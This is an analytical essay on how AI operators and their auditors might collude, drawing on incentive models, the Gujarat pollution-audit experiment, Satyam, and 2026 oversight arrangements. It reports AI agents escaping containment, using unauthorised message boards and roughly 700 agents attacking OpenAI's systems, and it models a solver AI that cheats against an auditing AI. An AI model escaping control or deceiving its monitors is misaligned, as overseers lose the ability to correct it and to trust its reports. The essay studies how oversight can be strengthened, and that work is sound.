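So far, the operator has approached the auditor only after the auditor found the failure. The operator can also pay the auditor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. In the resulting model, the principal can ignore advance payments if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between what it pays for a report with evidence and what it pays for an empty one.

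In the running example, there is a one-in-five chance that a failure has occurred, and a proper inspection costs the auditor 0.5 and always finds any failure. With a reward of 4 for reporting a failure, an honest inspection earns the auditor 0.8 on average, or 0.3 after costs. If the auditor skips the inspection, it gives up that 0.3 and faces an average penalty of 0.1, so it will skip for any bribe above 0.4. The operator will pay up to 1.7, because an honest inspection costs it 2 on average and a skipped one costs it 0.3.

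The auditor needed more than 4.5 to stay silent about a known failure, so paying in advance is much cheaper. The auditor may also feel less guilty about accepting an advance payment, since four times out of five there is no failure to find.

Let p be the probability of a failure and c the cost of inspecting. To make this kind of collusion unprofitable, the principal needs

r + q(F_O + F_A) ≥ G + c/p.

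The new term, c/p, is the average cost of inspection per failure found. Here it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the necessary reward from 8 to 10.5. If the auditor can avoid its penalty by claiming it never saw the evidence, the reward has to reach 11. If inspection cost only 0.1, a reward of 8.5 would be enough, consistent with Bac and Kucuksenel's result about cheap supervision.

A reward of 10.5 is larger than the operator's loss of 10, so it would also make inventing or staging failures profitable. Rewards alone therefore can't solve both problems in this version of the example. The principal would have to improve outside detection, increase penalties it can collect, or make inspection cheaper. It could also demand proof that the auditor opened the relevant logs, although an auditor can open a log without reading it carefully.

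### When heavier penalties weaken inspection

The deterrence condition treats q as fixed, so a heavier penalty always helps if the principal can collect it. A heavier penalty may not always help when detection depends on an inspector who chooses how often to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a solver, an AI model that answers questions, and an auditor, another model that decides whether to check the answers. Stronger penalties deter the solver from misbehaving but also leave less for the auditor to find, which weakens its incentive to check.

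In an invented example, the auditor earns 5 for catching a bad answer, pays 1 for each check, and pays nothing more for a false alarm. Checking therefore breaks even when one answer in five is bad. The solver gains 2 from a bad answer and pays a penalty of 10 if caught, so cheating breaks even when the auditor checks one answer in five. In the only equilibrium, the solver gives a bad answer 20 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 20 per cent of the time.

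Now suppose the solver loses 20 when caught. The checking rate halves to 10 per cent of answers, which is enough to keep the solver at its break-even point. The solver still misbehaves 20 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on the auditor's reward and costs. Doubling the auditor's reward to 10 would reduce misbehaviour to 10 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium isn't stable in general, and they propose adjusting the rewards continually during training. In experiments with a small language model, their method reduced false or unsupported output on programming tasks by as much as 52 per cent. This shows that adaptive rewards can help, but the experiments didn't directly test whether heavier penalties reduce checking. They also studied models in training, whose incentives may differ from those of companies and professional auditors.

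If the prediction does hold for human inspectors, it weakens the case for relying on fines. Suppose q in the running example comes from a regulator's inspectors, who check half as often after the operator's penalty doubles to 60. The operator's expected penalty stays at 1.5, but the auditor's falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the heavier fine makes collusion slightly more attractive. Victims look for intrusions for their own reasons, so a heavier fine wouldn't make them check less often.

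### Sizing deposits against coalitions

Taking a deposit in advance deals with offenders who can't pay. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a marketplace in which AI agents with different owners carry out tasks under smart contracts. Each agent locks up a deposit, called a stake, and loses part of it if it is caught cheating. For tasks whose results are hard to verify directly, three agents do the same work and the system accepts a result that two of them agree on.

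The stake must exceed the profit from cheating divided by the product of the probability of detection and the share of the stake that the system confiscates. Ruan and Zhang set that share at 0.33. To calculate the probability of detection, they assume that each honest agent has a 0.5 chance of noticing the cheating and that each agent has a 0.12 chance of being willing to collude, and they average over the possible numbers of colluders.

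| Colluders among the three agents | Probability of this number | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.875 |
| One | 0.279 | 0.750 |
| Two | 0.038 | 0 |
| Three | 0.002 | 0 |

The average is 0.805, so the stake has to be about 3.76 times the value of the task, or $376,259 for a task worth $100,000. The stake rises to $480,887 if each honest agent's chance of noticing is 0.33, and falls to $334,690 if the chance is 0.67. All these detection rates are assumptions. The estimate also assumes that the agents notice problems independently. If they all share the same blind spots, the average falls to 0.480 and the necessary stake rises to $631,145.

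The average of 0.805 is a poor guide to what deters a coalition, because nearly three quarters of it comes from the case where nobody colludes. Two agents who have already agreed to cheat hold the majority and face no chance of detection, so the calculated stake doesn't deter them. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that no finite stake can deter an attack that the system can't detect. They recommend five agents for valuable tasks, so that a coalition needs three members, which raises the average to 0.934 and lowers the calculated stake to $324,293. They also describe their prototype's stakes as only illustrative, since those stakes would deter cheating only for a profit of up to about ten cents.

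An operator and its only auditor are in the same position as two colluders out of three, because nobody else within the arrangement can contradict them. Their chance of being caught is therefore q, the probability of outside detection. At q = 0.05 and with a reward of 4, the pair would need to deposit 120 if the principal could confiscate all of it, or 360 if it could confiscate a third.

These deposits also cost honest parties money. Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up $376,259 for a day costs an honest agent about $52 in lost returns at 5 per cent a year. A hidden containment failure might come to light only years later, so audit deposits would have to stay locked for much longer. At the same rate, a deposit of 120 costs 6 a year, which is more than the reward of 4 for reporting a failure. Small audit firms might not be able to afford this, and Ruan and Zhang expect large stakes to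 favour well-funded participants in their own system.

Larger coalitions can need larger deposits per member. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a theoretical analysis of the cost of deterring collusion, gives the general condition when members' losses add up: every coalition that could form must stand to lose at least as much as it could gain. The coalition with the largest gain per member therefore determines the deposit, and it may not be the smallest coalition.

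Suppose an operator runs two systems, each with its own auditor, and hiding a failure in either is worth 10. Without rewards, an expected loss of 5 for each party would deter the operator from colluding with one auditor, because the pair's combined expected loss would equal its gain of 10. But all three could hide failures in both systems, gaining 20 for a combined expected loss of only 15. To prevent this, each party's expected loss must be at least 6.67.

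The same condition must hold throughout the period it covers, so the principal has to plan for the moment when the auditor's silence is worth most to the operator. If hiding a failure is worth 10 to the operator in an ordinary month but 15 just before a fundraising round, incentives designed for a gain of 10 would fail just before the round.

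## Can one of the colluding parties be induced to report the other?

A principal can often turn a bribed auditor into an informant by letting it confess to issuing a false certificate without punishment and keep the bribe. An operator who foresees this has little reason to offer a bribe. Getting the operator to report the auditor is harder, because the operator would have to reveal its own containment failure. Employees can also report the collusion, provided they don't lose more than they gain by doing so.

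### Setting two providers against each other

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a detailed scheme of this kind for cloud computing. A client pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers. A provider can save money by skipping the work and making up an answer, and the comparison won't catch this if both providers send the same false answer. The client could hire more providers, but paying three would probably cost more than doing the work in-house.

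The client therefore uses a smart contract called the Prisoner's contract, which works as follows:

1. Each provider pays in a deposit, d, and the client locks up the fee, w, that it owes each of them.
2. Both providers submit their answers by a deadline.
3. If the answers match, the client pays both fees and returns both deposits.
4. If the answers differ, a trusted third party runs the computation again for a fee, h. A provider who cheated loses its deposit. An honest provider gets its own fee and deposit back, plus whatever remains of the cheat's deposit after the third party's fee.

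If the computation costs a provider c, the deposit d must exceed c + h. With the invented figures w = 5, c = 3, h = 11 and d = 16, a provider who stays honest while the other cheats earns 5 − 3 + 16 − 11 = 7, more than the 5 it would earn by cheating too.

The providers can respond with a secret smart contract, the Colluder's contract. One provider, the leader, offers the other a bribe, b, which must be less than the cost, c, that the leader saves by cheating. Both also pay a second deposit, t, and a provider who doesn't send the agreed false answer loses that deposit to the other. Dong and colleagues require t to exceed w − c + 2d − h − b, which equals 22 when b is 1. The table uses t = 23 and gives the leader's payoff first.

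| What the providers submit | Prisoner's contract only | With the Colluder's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both send the correct answer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the leader sends the correct answer | 7, −16 | −17, 8 |
| Only the follower sends the correct answer | −16, 7 | 7, −16 |
| Both send the same false answer | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

Under the Prisoner's contract, each provider earns more by giving the correct answer, whatever the other does, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The Colluder's contract reverses this, making joint cheating the only equilibrium. Colluders could manage with a much smaller deposit. With these figures, any deposit t above 2 makes joint cheating an equilibrium that both providers prefer to honesty, so honesty is no longer coalition-proof.

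The client can offer the Traitor's contract, which protects the first provider to report the collusion. The follower waits until the leader has committed its money, tells the client, and only then joins the Colluder's contract. It sends the agreed false answer, so it keeps its collusion deposit and collects the bribe. It also sends the correct answer separately through the Traitor's contract. The client then calls in the third party, who finds that both providers cheated. The follower loses its original deposit of 16, but the Traitor's contract pays it w + 2d − h = 26.

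A follower who reports the collusion ends up with 8, compared with 6 for staying loyal, while the leader loses 17. A provider who foresees this never proposes collusion, so both providers send correct answers and earn 2. A false accusation is also unprofitable, because the reporter has to deposit h = 11 and loses it if neither provider cheated.

Dong and colleagues argue that the colluders can't usefully write another contract, because once the third party steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. This is true of the Colluder's contract they describe. But the blockchain also records the client's request for a recomputation, so colluders could add a clause that takes the follower's deposit whenever the client disputes two matching answers. The most likely explanation for such a dispute is that the follower reported the collusion. With this clause, the follower would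 lose 15 by reporting. The client could weaken the clause by disputing some matching answers at random, but would then sometimes have to pay the third party when nobody has cheated.

In trials on the public Ethereum network, running the Prisoner's contract cost up to $0.88, the Traitor's contract $0.53 and the Colluder's contract $0.42. The contract code worked and was cheap to run at 2017 prices, but the trials didn't test how real providers would behave.

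### How a public certificate secures a bribe

A smart contract can respond only to information that reaches its blockchain. The Colluder's contract works because the providers submit their encrypted answers there, which lets the contract check whether each provider kept its promise. A smart contract could likewise check an auditor's report if the auditor posts it as a signed certificate on a blockchain, but not if the auditor sends it privately to a regulator.

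The operator in the running example could lock up a bribe of 6 in a program that pays the auditor once the auditor's certificate appears and refunds the operator if the deadline passes without one. Bribery failed in a single engagement because it required trust, and the program removes that requirement. As before, the penalty of 10 for a false certificate would deter the auditor from reporting the bribe to the principal afterwards.

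The principal can copy the Traitor's contract by granting immunity, along with the usual reward, to an auditor who reports its own false certificate before anyone else exposes it. The auditor gets 10 by reporting and expects 5.5 by staying silent. The operator loses 16, compared with 10 if it had accepted an honest report and paid no bribe. A reward of 4 is now enough, half of what the deterrence inequality required. The principal has to let the auditor keep most of the bribe, or silence would again pay better.

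The operator can respond by delaying the payment. Suppose the program holds the bribe for a year and returns it to the operator if anyone withdraws the certificate. An auditor that reports during that year gets only the reward of 4, so it prefers to wait for the bribe. The principal could keep the auditor's report secret until the program pays the bribe, but the public would meanwhile rely on a false certificate, and the system might escape again.

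Compensating the auditor for the lost bribe would be even riskier. The operator and auditor could set up a bribe of 1,000, stage a failure and have the auditor report it. The program would return the 1,000 to the operator, the principal would pay the auditor another 1,000, and the two could share the profit. The principal therefore has to limit what it pays. If the operator can delay the bribe long enough, the reward has to rise to 8 again.

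### Where the comparison with cloud providers fails

Dong and colleagues' two providers do the same job, and either can expose the other by doing it honestly. An auditor can expose the operator in much the same way, but the operator can expose the auditor only by admitting that its own system escaped.

The scheme also depends on a third party who can establish the truth by repeating the computation, so a cloud provider who reports doesn't need convincing evidence. Someone investigating a containment failure has to rely on logs and witnesses instead, and the operator controls most of both. An auditor who reports would therefore need convincing evidence, and a careful operator would insist that the auditor destroy it before receiving the bribe. Immunity would then come too late, unless the auditor had secretly kept a copy.

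Finally, Dong and colleagues assume that the providers gain only the cost of the work they skip, with no money coming from outside the arrangement. They leave repeated dealings to future research. In the running example, though, most of the pressure to collude comes from outside losses and the auditor's hope of being rehired.

### Keeping the price of silence secret

The deterrence inequality assumes that the operator knows how large a bribe the auditor needs to stay silent. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, model a principal who varies the monitor's pay at random and reveals the amount only to the monitor.

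Suppose the principal in the running example offers a reward of 6 to seven auditors in ten and nothing to the other three. The operator knows these odds but not which kind of auditor it has. An auditor offered no reward will stay silent for any payment above 0.5, its expected penalty, while one offered a reward of 6 needs more than 6.5.

The operator can afford a bribe of at most 8.5. A bribe of just over 6.5 always works and saves the operator about 2. A bribe of just over 0.5 works only 30 per cent of the time but saves about 8 when it does, for an average of 2.4. The operator therefore offers the smaller bribe, and 70 per cent of failures are reported. A fixed reward of 6 would produce no reports, because the operator would know to pay a little over 6.5. The secret scheme costs the principal an average of 4.2 per failure, whereas a fixed reward would have to be 8 to get every failure reported.

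This advantage disappears if auditors can prove what they would earn, because the well-paid ones would show the operator their terms and ask for more. It also disappears if the auditor proposes the amount. An auditor that knows the operator can pay 8.5 will demand nearly that much, whatever its own reward, so every failure stays hidden.

Ortner and Chassang also find that whether random pay is best depends on what the operator and auditor already hide from each other. Suppose four in five auditors would feel so guilty about issuing a false certificate that they would need an extra 5 to do it, and the operator can't tell which ones. If the reward for reporting is fixed at 4.2, the operator can afford to bribe only the others, so 80 per cent of failures are reported. Under the secret scheme, which costs the same if every auditor reports, the operator's best offer is just over 5.5. That is also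 enough to bribe the guilty auditors who have no reward, so only 70 per cent of failures are reported.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't measure its effect in practice. In a 2016 draft, Ortner and Chassang described the potential benefits of random pay as large, but in the published abstract they claim only that it can be profitable. They also propose a way to evaluate policy changes using unverified reports, which would help a principal that doesn't know what auditors and operators are hiding from each other.

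### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have long tried to turn colluders against each other. In the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel escapes criminal prosecution. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes how the truck manufacturer MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other members €2.93 billion in total, with reductions for some based on how early and fully they cooperated.

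The case shows that immunity can bring a cartel member forward when the fines are large, but not how many cartels the policy prevents or misses.

Leniency would do less for an AI operator, which would still lose customers after disclosing a containment failure. Suppose fines make up 6 of the operator's loss of 10 from disclosure (another invented figure). If leniency removes the fines, the operator loses 4 by confessing. If it stays silent, it loses an expected 1.5 when the auditor also stays silent and 10 when the auditor reports. The operator should confess only if it thinks the auditor is at least 29 per cent likely to report. Leniency for the operator is useful mainly when the auditor also has a reason to report.

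### Rewards for employees

An employee who can prove the failure makes collusion more expensive, because the operator has to buy that person's silence too. Suppose the principal pays the reward of 4 to whichever auditor or employee reports first. The auditor still needs more than 4.5 to stay silent, and one employee with proof needs at least 4. Together these payments would use up the 8.5 that the operator can afford, even though the principal never pays more than one reward.

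This calculation assumes that the employee loses nothing by reporting. If they would lose a job worth more than 4, they have no financial reason to report, and the operator can use a believable threat of dismissal instead of a bribe.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* cites Nyreröd and Spagnolo's 2021 review of American reward schemes, including those in financial regulation. The review suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. A similar scheme for AI would need fines large enough to make an informant's share worth the risk to their career.

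### Thirty people who know

Some insiders may report without a reward. Suppose 30 people at the two firms know about a hidden failure and each has a 0.02 probability of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 0.45. Combined with the example's other outside evidence, this would raise q from 0.05 to 0.48, far above the 0.15 that makes collusion unprofitable with a reward of 4.

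Colleagues rarely decide independently whether to report. They hear the same warnings from managers, and they see what happened to the last person who spoke up. In each row of the next table, the average insider still has a 0.02 probability of reporting.

| How the insiders decide | Chance that someone reports |
|---|---|
| Independently | 45% |
| Half of workplaces are too fearful for anyone to report; in the rest, each person's probability is 0.04 | 35% |
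| Nine workplaces in ten are too fearful; in the rest, each person's probability is 0.2 | 10% |
| All 30 report together or not at all | 2% |

In the third row, q is 0.145, just below the threshold. The operator can also reduce the number of people who know. If only five people know, the chance that someone reports falls to about 10 per cent, even if they decide independently.

A regulator can make retaliation easier by reacting too predictably. If it inspects only after a tip, the operator can infer from an inspection that somebody talked, and may be able to guess who if few people knew. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, conclude that a successful policy must blur the connection between reports and interventions.

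Suppose the regulator receives a tip about one operator in ten. If it inspects 80 per cent of the operators that were reported and 20 per cent of those that weren't, an inspected operator can be only 31 per cent sure that someone reported it. But the regulator then doesn't act on one tip in five, and it inspects many operators without evidence against them.

### Protection for AI employees in late 2026

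On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, the company had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him.

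OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company doesn't dismiss people for doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

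The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

OpenAI hasn't published the details of the alleged violations, so neither outsiders nor employees can tell which account is right. Employees may therefore become more cautious even if the company's account is accurate. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If this fear is widespread, it is the kind of shared influence that makes the 45 per cent estimate too high.

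Legal protection depends on where employees work and whom they tell. A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protect people who report breaches of EU law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks to their managers or to state or federal authorities. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

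Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29, asking it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also describes two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, the executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. So insiders may speak up without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

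Clearer rules would help employees who want to cooperate with an auditor. Anthropic, for instance, has told its staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model architectures. But such rules offer little protection against collusion, because an employee who takes evidence to a corrupt auditor alerts one of the parties hiding it. Employees need a protected way to report collusion directly to the principal.

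## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An operator that hires its own auditor can reward the auditor's silence by renewing the contract. A principal can remove that incentive by choosing and paying the auditor itself. A large experiment on pollution audits in India combined this change with surprise checks and pay for accuracy, which together cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. AI developers still choose their own outside evaluators and largely decide what those evaluators may see.

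### Pollution audits in Gujarat

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator.

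The formal safeguards were strict. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

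The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, 233 of them entered a reformed system. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant paid nothing.
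3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

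Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Their readings would also have clustered in the band if plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit.

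Under the old system, 55.7 per cent of the colleges' readings across all pollutants were within the limits, and the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. Under the reformed system, the gap was 23.4 points smaller, so false reports of compliance fell from about 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. This helps to rule out the explanation that more honest firms joined the reform, because the same firm could be honest with one client and lenient with another, depending on who had hired it and who might check its work.

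Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

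The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They were also the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits improved behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

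### What the experiment cannot separate

Each plant in the reformed system got all the reforms at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each reform separately. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and back-checks are a weak deterrent if an auditor needs a reputation for leniency to find its next client.

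Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect separate from the reform's other parts, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The higher fee is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers, but the threat of back-checks and of losing future work gave them a reason to stop.

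The study also doesn't show how many false reports involved an agreement with the plant. An auditor that invented readings to save on laboratory fees would have filed the same sort of report as one that had agreed the result with the plant beforehand. The low prices and the ease of changing auditors suggest that plants were often buying a favourable result. The reform reduced both kinds of false report without anyone having to tell them apart.

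In the running example, assigning the auditor would remove the renewal contract worth 9, but a cash bribe of between 4.5 and 8.5 would still be possible. Back-checks could deter it. Suppose the principal re-inspects one audit in five and always finds a hidden failure when it does. The probability of exposure rises from 0.05 to 1 − (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.24, well above the 0.15 needed to make collusion unprofitable. If a re-inspection finds only half of hidden failures, the probability is 0.145, just below that threshold.

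Finding even half might be difficult, because a containment failure may be over within an hour and a later inspector would depend on the logs that remain. A polluting plant, by contrast, will probably still be polluting ten days later, the typical delay before a back-check in Gujarat. Back-checks would work better for lasting faults, such as the open internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular overlooked for months.

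The principal would also have to keep the re-inspectors honest. Duflo and colleagues measured the reform over only two years, and they warn that re-inspectors might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of about $7,300.

### Negligence and collusion at Satyam

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and Satyam Computer Services, an Indian software company, shows how hard collusion is to prove. In January 2009, Satyam's chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that more than $1 billion of the cash the company had reported did not exist. Satyam paid Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network to audit its accounts, and they had approved them for years.

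The US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised Satyam's audit firms in 2011 for failing to carry out basic checks, but it did not find a secret agreement between them and the company. Auditors normally ask a client's banks directly to confirm how much money the client has, but Satyam's auditors had let the company's managers handle the confirmations, which made it easy to supply false ones.

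In 2015, an Indian criminal court went further and convicted two of the auditors of conspiracy, along with Raju and other defendants. The auditors appealed. In 2019, an Indian tribunal overturned a two-year ban on the firms that employed them, ruling that the evidence against the firms established negligence rather than fraud.

The signed accounts alone could not show whether the auditor was careless or corrupt, because either would have approved them. If a penalty applies only when somebody proves collusion, auditors will escape it in many cases where a hidden failure comes to light. A penalty for missing what a competent auditor should have found is easier to apply, although it will sometimes punish honest mistakes.

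A client's money can also influence an auditor without any conspiracy. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Reformers have mostly let audited parties keep choosing and paying their auditors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but those companies still hire and pay their auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported the idea. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

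### Who investigated OpenAI, and on what terms

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine the Hugging Face intrusion: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Greenblatt says that METR took no payment from OpenAI, but that the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

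The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI set the period to begin on June 26, but nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from July 7 to 13. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the part of their attack on OpenAI's own systems that came after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them.

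Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, criticised these limits in a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. He thought the attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

The investigators were originally going to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After pointing out gaps in this data, they received a much fuller set of 1,196 on the last visit. According to The Decoder, METR had previously acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

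OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms, so the investigators could not publish everything they knew. They could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it had not, apart from the cases they described.

The investigators also disclosed a pressure unrelated to fees. They knew that a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said this affected how they drafted and redacted it. Nothing suggests that they hid a containment failure. They stood by their conclusions and published many damaging details, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

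But an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it examines. In the repeated version of the running example, an auditor whose contract had no fixed end kept quiet whenever the contract was worth more than 0.5 a year. Continued access to a leading AI company could be worth that much to a research group that needs the access for its work.

### Embedded evaluators and their other business

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come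 from a shared pool or governments.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. An unwelcome report could therefore put more than Accenture's evaluation contract at risk. But Accenture may have other clients to fall back on, since ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it will also evaluate other AI developers.

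On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argued that an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to violate the condition against other significant business. The signatories also wanted companies to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

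| Arrangement | Who chose the auditor | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee from OpenAI; free use of its models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

METR has also discussed using its own funding to embed staff at Anthropic, which would avoid direct payment from Anthropic. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR was not paid for its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

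Working closely with a company's staff also puts pressure on auditors. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that evaluators who socialise with employees will find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Keeping evaluators away from staff would protect their independence, but they would learn much less.

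OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

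OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The rule about employees matters for collusion as well as for ordinary auditing. An employee with evidence of a hidden failure would have to let OpenAI learn that they had approached Apollo before they could discuss the evidence properly. This could discourage the people best placed to correct an evaluator's report.

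### Why developers want control

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. A company that keeps its weights private would lose much of that investment if they leaked.

People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI also fear evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two possible precautions: having company staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Both could make leaks less likely, but they could also make collusion easier. Employees would be less willing to talk to evaluators in front of a colleague, and an evaluator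 with only one AI client would have more to lose by upsetting it.

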